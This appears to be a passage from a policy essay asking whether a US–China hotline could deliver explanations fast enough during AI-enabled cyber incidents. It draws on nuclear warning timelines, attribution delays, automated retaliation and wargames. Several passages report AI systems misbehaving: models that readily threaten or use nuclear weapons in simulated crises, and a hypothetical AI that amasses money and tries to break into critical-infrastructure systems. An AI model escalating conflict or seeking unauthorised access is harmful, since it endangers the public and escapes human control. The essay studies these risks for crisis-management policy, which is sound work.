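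Few hotline messages would fit into this twelve-minute window. In the five exchanges of June 1967, it took 5 to 13 minutes to translate a Soviet message and deliver it to President Johnson after it reached the Pentagon. Even if transmission had been instant, only three of the five messages would have reached him within twelve minutes, leaving him one to seven minutes to think. There would have been no time for a question and an answer, since the fastest exchange took 27 minutes.

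But the twelve-minute limit is partly a matter of policy, because it applies only if the president must give the order before the missiles land. Hays describes two alternatives, launching after the first nuclear explosions or waiting until the attack is over, and explains that the United States deliberately keeps its preference vague. Brown and Lewis want presidents to tell the armed forces to plan for retaliation over several days, using weapons that can survive a first strike, such as submarine missiles. The government would then have days to decide, even with missiles in the air, provided that someone with the authority to give the order also survived.

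A different proposal, known as de-alerting, would make the weapons themselves slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, opposed this. In a crisis, both sides might race to make their weapons ready again, and one might attack before the other had finished.

### How an intrusion could import the deadline

If a cyber intrusion makes leaders believe that missiles are on their way or soon will be, they can face the same deadline to respond as in a missile attack, even though the intrusion itself has no flight time.

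The most direct way to do this is with false data. If an intruder made the warning system show missiles that did not exist, officers would begin the same procedure as for a real attack. Something similar happened by accident in November 1979, when a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on the live screens of the North American air defence command. Officers held a threat assessment conference, the first step in the procedure that Hays describes, but did not go on to the next, a missile attack conference. The American system checks warnings against independent sources, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, so an intruder would have to falsify the data from both consistently.

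An intruder could also delay the warning of a real attack. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, argues that warning crews do not expect a surprise attack and tend to look for harmless explanations. An enemy might persuade them that a nuclear explosion was a meteorite, or stage false alarms until they became reluctant to report a real attack. If doubt added five minutes to the six in the eighteen-minute calculation, the president would have seven minutes instead of twelve.

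Leaders might also feel pressure to respond quickly when no missile has been launched. If they find an intruder in a command network, they may fear that their orders will soon stop getting through. It can also be hard to tell which networks are part of nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other military networks feed into them. Hays notes that the satellites certified to carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic. An intruder looking for ordinary military secrets could easily end up in a system that the victim regards as part of its nuclear deterrent.

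The victim might also suspect an attempt to disarm it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which would disable an enemy's missiles before they could be fired. A 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy already discussed the idea. A government that knows its rival wants this ability has reason to treat an unexplained intrusion as the start of such an operation.

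Leaders could sincerely hold this fear and still overestimate the urgency. The United States sends launch orders simultaneously by satellite, by several kinds of radio and from aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines, so an intruder who disabled one route would not cut off the president. A country with fewer weapons and links has less reason for confidence. But when no missile is in flight, leaders on either side can only guess how long their network will last, and new information can change that guess.

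### What governments did after four attacks

Most cyber attacks do not involve nuclear command. The table shows how long the US government took to respond publicly to four serious operations that it blamed on Russia.

| Operation | Start of the count | First US public attribution | US sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election hacking | 14 June 2016, press report of the intrusion | 7 October 2016 (115 days) | 29 December 2016 (198 days) |
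| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, attack | 15 February 2018 (233 days) | 15 March 2018 (261 days) |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020, public disclosure | 5 January 2021, as "likely" Russian (23 days) | 15 April 2021 (123 days) |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022, attack | 10 May 2022 (75 days) | None announced with the attribution |

Viasat is an American satellite company. Attackers disabled tens of thousands of its customers' modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine.

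Governments did not visibly respond sooner to attacks that spread faster. NotPetya spread faster than the other three and crossed Maersk's network in seven minutes, but it took the longest to attribute, at 233 days.

The public dates exaggerate how long governments took to reach a conclusion. President Obama had confronted Putin in private a month before the U.S. public statement of October 2016. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya four days after the attack, while the U.S. government waited more than seven months and then blamed Russia on the same day as the British government. Officials may have spent some of that time gathering evidence and some persuading allies to join them.

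Nobody outside government can count the covert responses, though one occasionally becomes public. In June 2019, American officials told reporters that US Cyber Command had attacked Iranian computers within a day of Iran shooting down an American drone. The United States was responding to a missile rather than a hack, but the case shows that a government can use a cyber weapon quickly and quietly if it already has access to the target.

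The record also contains little evidence about wartime. The Viasat attack was part of a war, but the United States was not fighting Russia, and Ukraine was dealing with an invasion. Israel acted much faster in May 2019, during a few days of rocket fire and air strikes between it and Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza. The Israeli armed forces said they had stopped a Hamas cyber operation and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Israel was already carrying out air strikes, so it needed no separate decision to go to war. The long intervals in the table come from cases where waiting did governments little harm, so they don't show how fast the same governments could act if they expected another attack.

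### When software acts first

An automated response leaves almost no time for a government to decide. Most such responses stay inside the defender's own network, where the software blocks traffic or disconnects a machine. A mistake there may be expensive, but another government has little reason to see it as an attack. It has more reason to do so if the software retaliates in someone else's network.

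No government has publicly acknowledged a system that retaliates in this way. The best-known claim comes from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. He told Wired magazine in 2014 that the NSA was working on MonsterMind, a program that would block foreign attacks and could also strike back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries, so the program might hit an innocent party. The NSA has never confirmed his account.

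The United States has been more open about giving people permission in advance. A 2018 law allows the armed forces to act in foreign networks against a sustained campaign of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, if the president or the defense secretary orders it. A presidential directive that year made it easier for the defense secretary to approve operations without White House agreement to each one. These measures shorten the approval process for a counterattack, but a person still has to order it.

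The legal limits on automation are stricter for nuclear weapons than for cyber operations. Congress declared in its defence law for fiscal 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for human judgment over the use of force, does not cover cyber capabilities. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives technical reasons why states are unlikely to hand nuclear decisions to machines. An enemy could manipulate the data a system relies on, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Manipulated data is a problem for cyber retaliation too, but the lack of training data is much less of one, because defenders see intrusions every day.

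A legal requirement for human control may achieve little if the person has no time to exercise it. In a response published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao argues that in many supposedly supervised systems, the human gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

Some governments may want to remove humans from the decision to retaliate. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating 2026) recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis. If Kennedy had programmed weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the American blockade, and Moscow had believed it, the threat might have been more convincing than one he could still withdraw. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports a survey experiment in which British MPs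 and members of the public found automated nuclear threats more credible. But such a threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a secret program for cyber retaliation carries the same risk of error without deterring anyone.

Automation can also give people more time. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system whose special missiles would broadcast the launch order to surviving nuclear forces after an American strike. It was dangerous, but leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Software that isolates a damaged network could help in the same way with far less danger, because officials who know the damage has stopped can take longer to respond.

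### The flash crash and the "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 9 per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses this "flash crash" to explain how a "flash war" might begin, with each side's software reacting to the other's faster than people could follow.

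American regulators who reconstructed the crash found that an investment firm had set a program to sell a large block of futures contracts without regard to price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, human investors then added to the fall by selling parts of their portfolios. The futures exchange's software ended the slide by pausing trading for five seconds.

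Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast, but battlefields have none. This makes the comparison with markets more worrying, and so does the permanence of physical damage. Exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but governments cannot undo the destruction of a power station.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Traders share one market and see the same prices, so information about one program's sale reaches all the others immediately. Rival states' defensive programs monitor only their own networks. A trading program also needs only an order and an account to sell, whereas a program that retaliates needs a way into the target, which people may have spent months preparing, as NotPetya's makers did.

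A simple model helps to show when an exchange would run out of control. Let r be the average number of automated retaliations that each retaliation provokes from the other side. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is the average number of further retaliations that each retaliation triggers, one retaliation leads to two in total when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the exchange continues until something external stops it, such as a human order or a shortage of reachable targets. In the stock market flash crash of May 2010, selling caused more selling, so r was briefly above 1. Software that only blocks traffic has an r close to zero, because it gives the other side nothing to retaliate against. A flash war therefore requires both governments to authorise automatic counterattacks and to keep enough prepared access to each other's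 systems to continue them. No public evidence shows that any pair of states has done so.

Even a brief cyber exchange could be serious, since a single counterattack might reach a missile-warning network. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* observes that arguments about AI and escalation generally assume uncertainty has strongly negative effects. But uncertainty may also make leaders cautious, and researchers can test which effect is stronger by putting people in simulated crises.

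### What people choose in experiments and games

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented members of the American public with attacks on the United States that had comparable effects but were carried out by cyber operations, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyber attack. Schneider had earlier found that players in war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 also tended to hold back after cyber attacks. Neither group faced real casualties or an angry electorate, but the war game players included people with experience of such decisions.

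Schneider now runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, including one about an AI system that coordinates a fleet's defences during a crisis over Taiwan. People from government, the armed forces, industry and universities played this game between August 2023 and November 2024, according to Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a version in which 107 experts advised the US president on how an American carrier group should respond to a swarm of Chinese militia boats.

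Keating played on the Chinese side in a later session. His team had to decide whether to switch on a system that could save seconds in an attack but had been only 95 per cent accurate in tests. If it judged 20 approaching vessels and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The team turned it on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and the two countries came close to war.

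Every group in that session kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This is encouraging evidence about what people want, but the organisers scripted the malfunction, so the game can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail. The game also concerned ships and missiles rather than computer networks, and officials might delegate more readily if they expected a mistake to destroy data rather than kill people.

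A more recent exercise, run in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, dealt directly with cyber attacks. Members of two House committees led the American response to a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reported that the lawmakers had to weigh their responses to attacks on American infrastructure. A single exercise without a comparison group can show politicians what the choices feel like, but it can't establish whether AI made them more likely to escalate. An earlier set of CSIS games, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, examined the effect of AI and found that players' sense of the risk was unlikely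 to depend on which side had the better systems.

Games in which AI models replace the human players have produced less consistent results. Keating mentions a King's College London study in which leading models readily used nuclear threats and tactical nuclear weapons. By contrast, the models in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* twice found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and also changed other features of the earlier study's design, so they do not claim to know the cause. If the instructions were the cause, the goal officials give an automated system matters at least as much as its speed.

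Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the largest experiment on cyber attacks and nuclear command, with 580 players, and published the results in 2023. They told some teams that their own nuclear command network had a weakness and gave some a way to attack the rival's. Teams that feared for their own network did not rush to use nuclear weapons, despite the usual "use it or lose it" worry. Teams that could attack the rival's network were more dangerous, because confidence in that ability encouraged them to go after the rival's nuclear forces. The vulnerable teams reacted by delegating launch authority in advance or automating it. Even before an attack, leaders who fear they will respond too slowly may therefore eliminate their own time to decide.

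## Whether the decision would come before the message is read

The teams in Schneider's experiment that gave up their time to decide expected an attack to move faster than they could. Analysts in China and the United States describe the same fear about real governments. If they are right, a government might order retaliation before reading its rival's explanation, and a hotline would be of little use.

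### The argument and the people behind it

Part of the argument comes from the two papers Brookings published in September 2026. Jiang argues that automated defences could react to each other too quickly for people to step in. To prevent the worst cases, Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to begin an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, Jiang proposes similar limits and adds protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

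Chinese military writers had given similar warnings earlier. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most by writers at military or defence-industry institutions. Almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to control. The writers worried about the faster pace of operations, commanders handing decisions to machines, and clashes in cyberspace that spread beyond it. Some thought autonomous systems might push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

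Bresnick cautions that none of these articles is authoritative military guidance. Scholars who study AI and war also have some reason to stress how much AI will change it. But these authors were not repeating an official line, since they appear to disagree with Chinese crisis theory, which holds that Beijing can control an escalation and gain from it. Most of that theory predates military AI.

The idea that machines might outpace commanders is older still. CNAS (2021), the think tank where Scharre works, reported that Chinese scholars called the point at which this happens a battlefield "singularity". Cyber specialists had a different worry at the time. A 2021 joint report by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment dealt with cyber operations that affect nuclear command. Jiang (2026) recalls in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability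 in Emerging Technologies* that Chinese strategists feared uncertainty over who had attacked would lead to miscalculation, a danger that exists even if the attack is slow.

Put together, these claims support an argument with four premises:

1. The effects of a cyber attack arrive faster than a message about it.
2. The government under attack has to choose its response within that time.
3. It would have chosen differently if it had read the message first.
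4. Nothing that the two governments arranged beforehand could have done the message's work.

If all four premises are true, a hotline can't prevent the retaliation that governments built it to prevent. The first two imply that the message would come too late. The third implies that a timely message would have made a difference, and the fourth that nothing else could replace it.

None of these writers defends the whole argument. Jiang accepts the first half for automated exchanges but still calls for a hotline. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University evidently expects hotlines and similar mechanisms to help, since he warns that commanders could lose control of a high-speed battlefield "in the absence of effective mechanisms for communication and crisis management".

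### Fast effects and forced choices

The first premise is true of worms but doubtful for most intrusions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to gain administrative control, while Kosygin and Johnson once exchanged messages in 27 minutes. But if a government needs days to approve a message, even a slow intruder would finish first. The attack may also delay the message. Jiang considers cases in which a cyberattack paralyses a country's power and communications. Officials would then have to find a working line before sending anything.

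But the speed of the attack matters only when it shortens the time available to decide, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

The Arms Control Association notes that leaders may have days or weeks even for some nuclear decisions. Governments took longer than that to publicly blame Russia for the election hacking, NotPetya and Viasat. Defenders of the second premise can reply that these were not the dangerous cases, and that AI will make dangerous cases more common. Qi lists shorter decision times first among the risks of military AI.

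AI might also give commanders a better picture of events and therefore more time to make an informed choice, according to War on the Rocks. Jiang expects AI to speed up reactions and improve awareness, but also to cause information overload. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning comes 20 minutes before an attack lands and staff need 8 minutes to assess it, which leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader has 17. But if the attacker's AI also shortens the warning to 10 minutes, the leader has only 7, which is less time than before either side used AI.

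Leaders could also lose their time to decide by handing the decision to software. AI Frontiers argues that they won't do so with nuclear weapons. In a democracy, a leader who even proposed it might have to leave office, since only 3 per cent of Americans say that people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions to anyone or anything. These are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear launch would be automated, but they apply less to a program that strikes back at a foreign server, because voters might never hear of it and a leader might see it as a technical matter.

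The second premise therefore holds when leaders believe missiles are in the air and when software makes the choice, but it fails for most cyber attacks on record.

### Whether the message would have changed anything

A guilty government could also call its attack an accident, so the effect of a message depends on who would be likely to send one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

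odds of a deliberate attack after the message = odds before × (chance that a guilty government sends it / chance that an innocent government sends it)

Suppose the victim's leaders start with even odds that the rival government ordered the attack. They think a government that didn't order it would send an explanation in time in 80 per cent of cases, and one that did would do so in 40 per cent. (All these figures are assumptions.) If the message arrives, the odds that the rival government ordered the attack fall to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, a probability of one third. If nothing arrives, the odds rise to 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, a probability of three quarters. Leaders who would retaliate at 60 per cent would hold back if the message arrived and strike if it didn't.

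On these numbers the third premise is true. But a hotline with a reputation for quick answers makes silence look more like guilt, so an innocent government that sends its explanation an hour late may be worse off than if the hotline had never existed. Silence from a government known to be slow is weaker evidence. If Beijing needs days to approve any message, it is hardly more likely to write within the first hour when it is innocent than when it is guilty, and officials in Washington should infer almost nothing from its silence. This somewhat reduces the risk of wrongly blaming Beijing, provided those officials remember how slow it is.

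Suspicion also weakens the message. Jiang describes trust between China and the United States on cybersecurity as very low and says each often accuses the other of attacks. If the victim starts out 75 per cent sure that the attack was deliberate, the same explanation lowers that only to 60 per cent, the level at which these imaginary leaders would strike.

However, people sometimes hold back without a message from the other side. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported an American missile launch in 1983. He judged the warning false and did not alert his superiors. A government with enough officers like Petrov might wait regardless of what its rival said, so a message's late arrival would matter less. But one case can't show how common such judgement is. Petrov also had to decide only whether the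 missiles existed, whereas after a cyber attack the damage may be real, and checking the data more closely won't reveal who ordered the attack.

### What governments can settle beforehand

One clear advantage of a peacetime agreement over a crisis message is that the decision-maker already knows about it when the alarm sounds. Under Sisson's rule, for example, both countries would forbid their AI systems to start attacks on nuclear command. Machines might then cause fewer such incidents, and there would be fewer messages to send.

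The rule makes accidents rarer, but it could also make it more important to explain any that still occur. A government that has promised to let only humans start such attacks gives its rival a reason to think that a human started any attack that happens. The rival might accept that the software had malfunctioned or that an outsider had taken it over, the possibilities that worry Sisson herself, but somebody would have to tell it.

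Nuclear policy may be more helpful. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe a promise not to use nuclear weapons first simplifies nuclear command and relieves time pressure. He thinks classic deterrence will keep working as long as each side can reliably strike back after an attack. Leaders who are confident they can strike back don't need to fire before they know what happened. But a rival can break its promise, and a leader who sees missiles on the screen may suspect the rival has done so.

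The fourth premise is correct in that governments cannot use a standing promise to convey facts about a particular attack, such as which server controls it or that the operators have lost control of their own tool. But the premise is wrong if it means that only a message can prevent retaliation. Governments can instead arrange to have longer to decide, so that the message arrives in time.

### Four timelines

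The table applies the inequality to four invented cases. The second column is the sum of t_notice, t_authorise, t_send and t_read. The first response is the victim's first action against the suspected attacker, and the second response is the next hostile act by either side. Each window for a response starts at the event that prompts it. Researchers measured the ten minutes in the first row during the Slammer outbreak, and the twelve minutes in the second row are Global Zero's estimate. All the other numbers are assumptions.

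| Case | Time until the message is read | Time until most of the damage is done | Window for the first response | Window for the second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm in civilian networks | 3 h + 6 h + 1 h + 1 h = 11 h | 10 min (measured) | 7 days | 7 days |
| False missiles in a nuclear warning system | 5 + 10 + 2 + 8 = 25 min | At once | 12 min (estimated) | 12 min |
| Two automated defences | 30 + 60 + 10 + 20 = 120 min | 20 s | 2 s | 6 h, for a human decision |
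| Slow AI-driven intrusion, found after 40 days | 2 + 5 + ½ + ½ = 8 days | Before anyone notices | 60 days | 60 days |

For each case, the result depends on what the message is meant to achieve.

| Case | Stopping the damage | Preventing the first response | Preventing the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm in civilian networks | Too late | In time | In time |
| False missiles in a nuclear warning system | Too late | Too late | Too late |
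| Two automated defences | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Slow AI-driven intrusion | Too late | In time | In time |

The damage could not be stopped in any of the table's cases, but the column is a little too pessimistic because the attackers could still give the victim technical details that speed up repairs. Maersk would surely have welcomed such details during its ten days of rebuilding.

In the worm case, the government that made the code learns from the news that the code has escaped. The seven-day window is cautious, since the quickest public attribution among the four Russian operations took 23 days. The other three stages take five hours in all, so approval could take up to 163 hours, or nearly seven days, and the message would still be in time for the first response. Even a bureaucracy that needs several days to approve the message would probably meet that limit.

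The pessimists are most clearly right in the second case, where software from one country has made false missiles appear on the other's screens and the country responsible wants to say that it has launched nothing. Its message arrives 13 minutes too late. Even if officials had permission in advance, so that approval took no time, the message would take 15 minutes, and the leader has only 12 to decide. A leader who waited would learn the truth without the message after about half an hour, when no missile had landed, but one who did not wait would already have launched real missiles. The other side would then have its own 12 minutes to decide how to respond.

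Suppose instead that technicians find the intruder in the warning system, but the screens show no missiles and leaders believe they can safely wait six hours. The same 25-minute message then arrives with more than five hours to spare. In this case, whether the message arrives in time depends more on how the intruder shows up than on how fast the code is.

In the third case, Jiang's, one defensive program misclassifies the other's reaction as an attack. Each program responds in two seconds. If each retaliation provokes an average of 0.9 further retaliations, the exchange lasts about ten moves, or 20 seconds, and no hotline could interrupt it. People then have six hours to decide whether to stop there or escalate.

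Some of what this case requires may be on the way. Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations* quotes the American cyber strategy of March 2026, which promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption may well mean acting in other people's networks. The sentence leaves open whether a person would have to approve each action. If so, the first response would take far longer than two seconds.

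The result of the third case also depends on which governments are involved. Noticing, sending and reading take an hour in total, so the sender can spend up to five hours on approval. Johnson approved a reply in eleven minutes on 10 June 1967, but Freeman expects the Chinese leadership to need days. If approval takes two days, the channel time is 49 hours, and the message is read after both the human and the automated decisions.

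The fourth case allows the most time, since the sender could spend 57 days on approval before missing the first response. Real cases move at a similar pace. Anthropic announced the Chinese espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it. Congress discussed it at a hearing on 17 December, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. China has been no quicker to speak publicly when it considers itself the victim. Jiang notes that its Ministry of State Security said in October 2025 that it had evidence of American attacks since 2022 on the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time.

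A slow intrusion poses a different problem, because the victim may not notice it. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that undetected attacks are more alarming than the one Anthropic caught on its own platform. A government that sent an explanation before the victim raised an alarm would be confessing to something the victim had not discovered, and few would do so.

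### Stopping the next round

Defenders of hotlines can concede that a message would come too late to prevent the first response in two of the four cases. Their main reply is that hotlines are chiefly for preventing further escalation. A crisis rarely becomes a war between great powers in a single step, and a message that arrives after the first exchange can still keep leaders from ordering another attack.

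The hotline's record supports them, since Kosygin first used it after the war of June 1967 had begun. The last of that war's timed exchanges was also the fastest. The channel can get faster as a crisis goes on because people have already noticed the crisis, the leaders are in the room and the translators know the subject. The time available for a decision may shorten too, but the stages that usually cause the longest delays will be partly complete.

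Lonergan judges the planned US–China channel for AI incidents by a similarly modest standard. She expects it at best to lower the risk of accidental escalation, and points out that it would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them. Such a line can be worth having even if it never prevents a first response.

A message sent before the first response only has to explain an accident. After that response, both sides have been harmed, and each may want to know that the other will stop, which requires a question and an answer. In the third case, this doubles the channel time to four hours, which still fits within the six hours, but not if one side needs two days to approve its reply.

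Retaliation may also close the channel. Bresnick notes that China cut off military communication after Pelosi visited Taiwan, though the visit harmed nobody. A counterattack that damaged a Chinese power station would give Beijing a stronger reason to do the same, and leaders on both sides would face an angrier public. An article in China-US Focus calls an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of the trouble with earlier Sino-American channels, but that trouble arose mostly in crises in which leaders could delay a decision.

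The scholars in Bresnick's survey think AI makes a crisis uncontrollable. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they would see waiting in silence less as a way to gain an advantage and more as a gamble. But Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its approach.

The argument that a hotline can still help in later rounds answers the pessimists when the first response is limited and leaders have hours before the next one. It is weakest after a nuclear launch, when the stakes are highest, because the next decision may come as quickly as the first. A hotline might still help to end a war after a few strikes, but it would already have failed at its main task.

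### Jiang's hotline

Jiang warns that automated exchanges could move too fast for humans, but also recommends a hotline on which humans would talk. If the hotline is meant to stop an automated exchange, the recommendation contradicts the warning, and better hotline technology would not resolve the contradiction.

His other work suggests that he has later decisions in mind. In his brief of May 2026, Jiang asks for new hotlines for "extreme situations" such as nuclear strikes, or cyberattacks and AI interference that have paralysed power and communications. In those situations the first attack has already happened, and the aim is to keep the conflict from escalating. Before that point he relies on other safeguards, including the ban on AI attacks against nuclear command and technical measures such as kill switches. Leaders would use the hotline in the hours after an attack, while rules would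 have to govern the first seconds.

The September proposal is harder to place in this division, because its explanation is supposed to arrive before the other side treats an incident as deliberate. The message might come soon enough to prevent retaliation ordered by a person, but if software retaliates, the hotline can only help afterwards, when leaders decide how to interpret the damage. The case for the hotline is therefore strongest if governments also keep automatic retaliation out of their defences, so that the message can still influence a human decision.

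The harder problem for Jiang is getting approval in Beijing. A dedicated military line would make sending a message faster, but in the third case Beijing would also have to approve the text within five hours. Jiang describes what a Chinese message might say, and Freeman doubts that anyone below the top leadership could send it in that time. Neither has a timed Chinese example that would settle the question.

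## Proposals for channels that work in time

A faster military line would save little time if Beijing still took two days to approve each message. Several proposals are therefore meant to settle the approval in peacetime. Others would keep the line working, help officials recognise an incident sooner, or give the government under attack more time to decide.

### Permission before the crisis

The usual model is the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. It requires each side to report nuclear accidents immediately, and two of its other requirements would suit cyber attacks. The government whose weapon is involved in an accident must try to make the weapon harmless. A government that detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications must also tell the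 other side at once if the interference could lead to nuclear war. The likely victim must therefore alert its rival while still working out what an intruder wants.

Christian Ruhl, who manages a catastrophic-risk fund at the charity Founders Pledge, proposed a similar agreement for Washington and Beijing in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. It would cover AI incidents, and the two governments could also warn each other of major training runs for new models and of new military systems that use AI. Ruhl thinks the idea is politically possible because experts in both countries support measures of this kind. A US commission on AI suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet deal on incidents at sea, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, has also cited that deal as a model. But Ruhl's fund paid for the CNAS study that developed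 the commission's idea, so this support is not entirely independent of his own.

A duty to report shortens t_authorise. Officials have to decide only whether the event qualifies, not whether telling the rival is wise, and a duty officer may be able to make that decision. In the worm case of the previous section, approval took six of the eleven hours. If a duty to report cut this to one hour, the other government would read the message after six hours instead of eleven. The three hours that officials took to notice the escape would not change.

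The duty may be harder to apply to cyber operations than to nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow both admitted to having nuclear weapons, so neither revealed much by reporting an accident with one. An intelligence agency that reported losing control of a tool inside a rival's network would be admitting that it had put the tool there. Governments would probably report a company's runaway test agent or a fault in a defensive program they had already declared. They would be tempted to stay silent about covert operations, which are likely to alarm the victim most.

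Governments could save more time by also agreeing on the wording of messages in advance. Jiang's suggestions for what a hotline message might say come close to this. The two sides would agree on a holding message in both languages, with blanks for the affected system, the time, a contact and the hour of the next message. A watch officer would have standing permission to fill in the blanks and send it. If approval then took ten minutes, sending took five, and reading took half an hour because nobody had to translate, the total in the worm case would fall from eleven hours to three and three-quarters.

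In the false-missile case, the message might just arrive in time. Noticing takes five minutes. If the message needs no time for approval, one minute to send and four to read, the leader sees it after ten minutes and has two left. But a holding message is weak evidence of innocence because a guilty government loses almost nothing by sending one. If an innocent government would send one in 95 per cent of cases and a guilty one in 90 per cent, a victim who was 50 per cent sure of a deliberate attack becomes 49 per cent sure. The fuller explanation in the previous section lowered that figure to 33 per cent.

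A holding message can therefore help more when leaders have several hours. It tells the victim's officials whom to call and when to expect the next message, which gives them a reason to delay a response. The sender can make it more convincing by adding something the victim can check, such as the address of the server that controls the code. But the officer on watch may not have that information yet, and finding it uses up some of the time that the prepared text saved.

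### The line itself

Ruhl would accept either a dedicated AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. The second option needs no new equipment and could start at once, but the two existing lines he names work only if someone in Beijing answers, and Chinese officials have often declined to. He acknowledges that record and sees it as a reason to build a habit of using hotlines.

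One of his examples suggests how the habit might begin. China learns that an AI system at a company in a third country is behaving strangely, accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act together. Neither government is a suspect, so the caller has less to prove, and both would gain if the call were answered.

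Unlike a telephone, a text line lets the receiving end acknowledge a message without replying to it. The sender then knows that the text has arrived and can stop trying other routes. The receipt also rules out a broken line as the reason for any silence. A Chinese duty officer might hesitate to send even a receipt, so the equipment could send it automatically.

A receipt for a written warning does not shorten the time leaders take to read the warning, and an automatic receipt proves only that the text reached a machine. Receipts could also make leaders less willing to connect the line. Leaders who refuse a call can still claim that nobody told them what it was about, but that claim is harder to make once a receipt shows that a written warning arrived.

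CATALINK, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is meant to be a resilient global communications system that helps prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. A resilient link saves time only when the ordinary line is down, but then it can save hours. After the attack on the Pentagon in 2001, for example, the risk reduction centre served as a spare route to Moscow.

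Spare routes help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three routes has a 10 per cent chance of being down and the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If a single power cut would disable all three and has a 2 per cent chance of happening, that chance rises to about 2 per cent. A cyber attack that paralyses power and communications, the case Jiang worries about, would also disable all three at once.

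The institute's own staff call for more than equipment. In the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

Machine-readable alerts would let one government's software send warnings directly to the other's, in a fixed format that needs no translation. Computer security teams already share technical details of attacks this way. Between rival states, an alert could help the victim block harmful code within seconds. Alerts would be much less useful for explaining intentions, because an intruder might forge one and a false alarm would reach the other government before anyone had checked it.

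### Meetings between crises

Technicians can also lose time because the two sides describe the same event differently or do not know whom to contact. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum to settle such questions in advance. It would have four tasks:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
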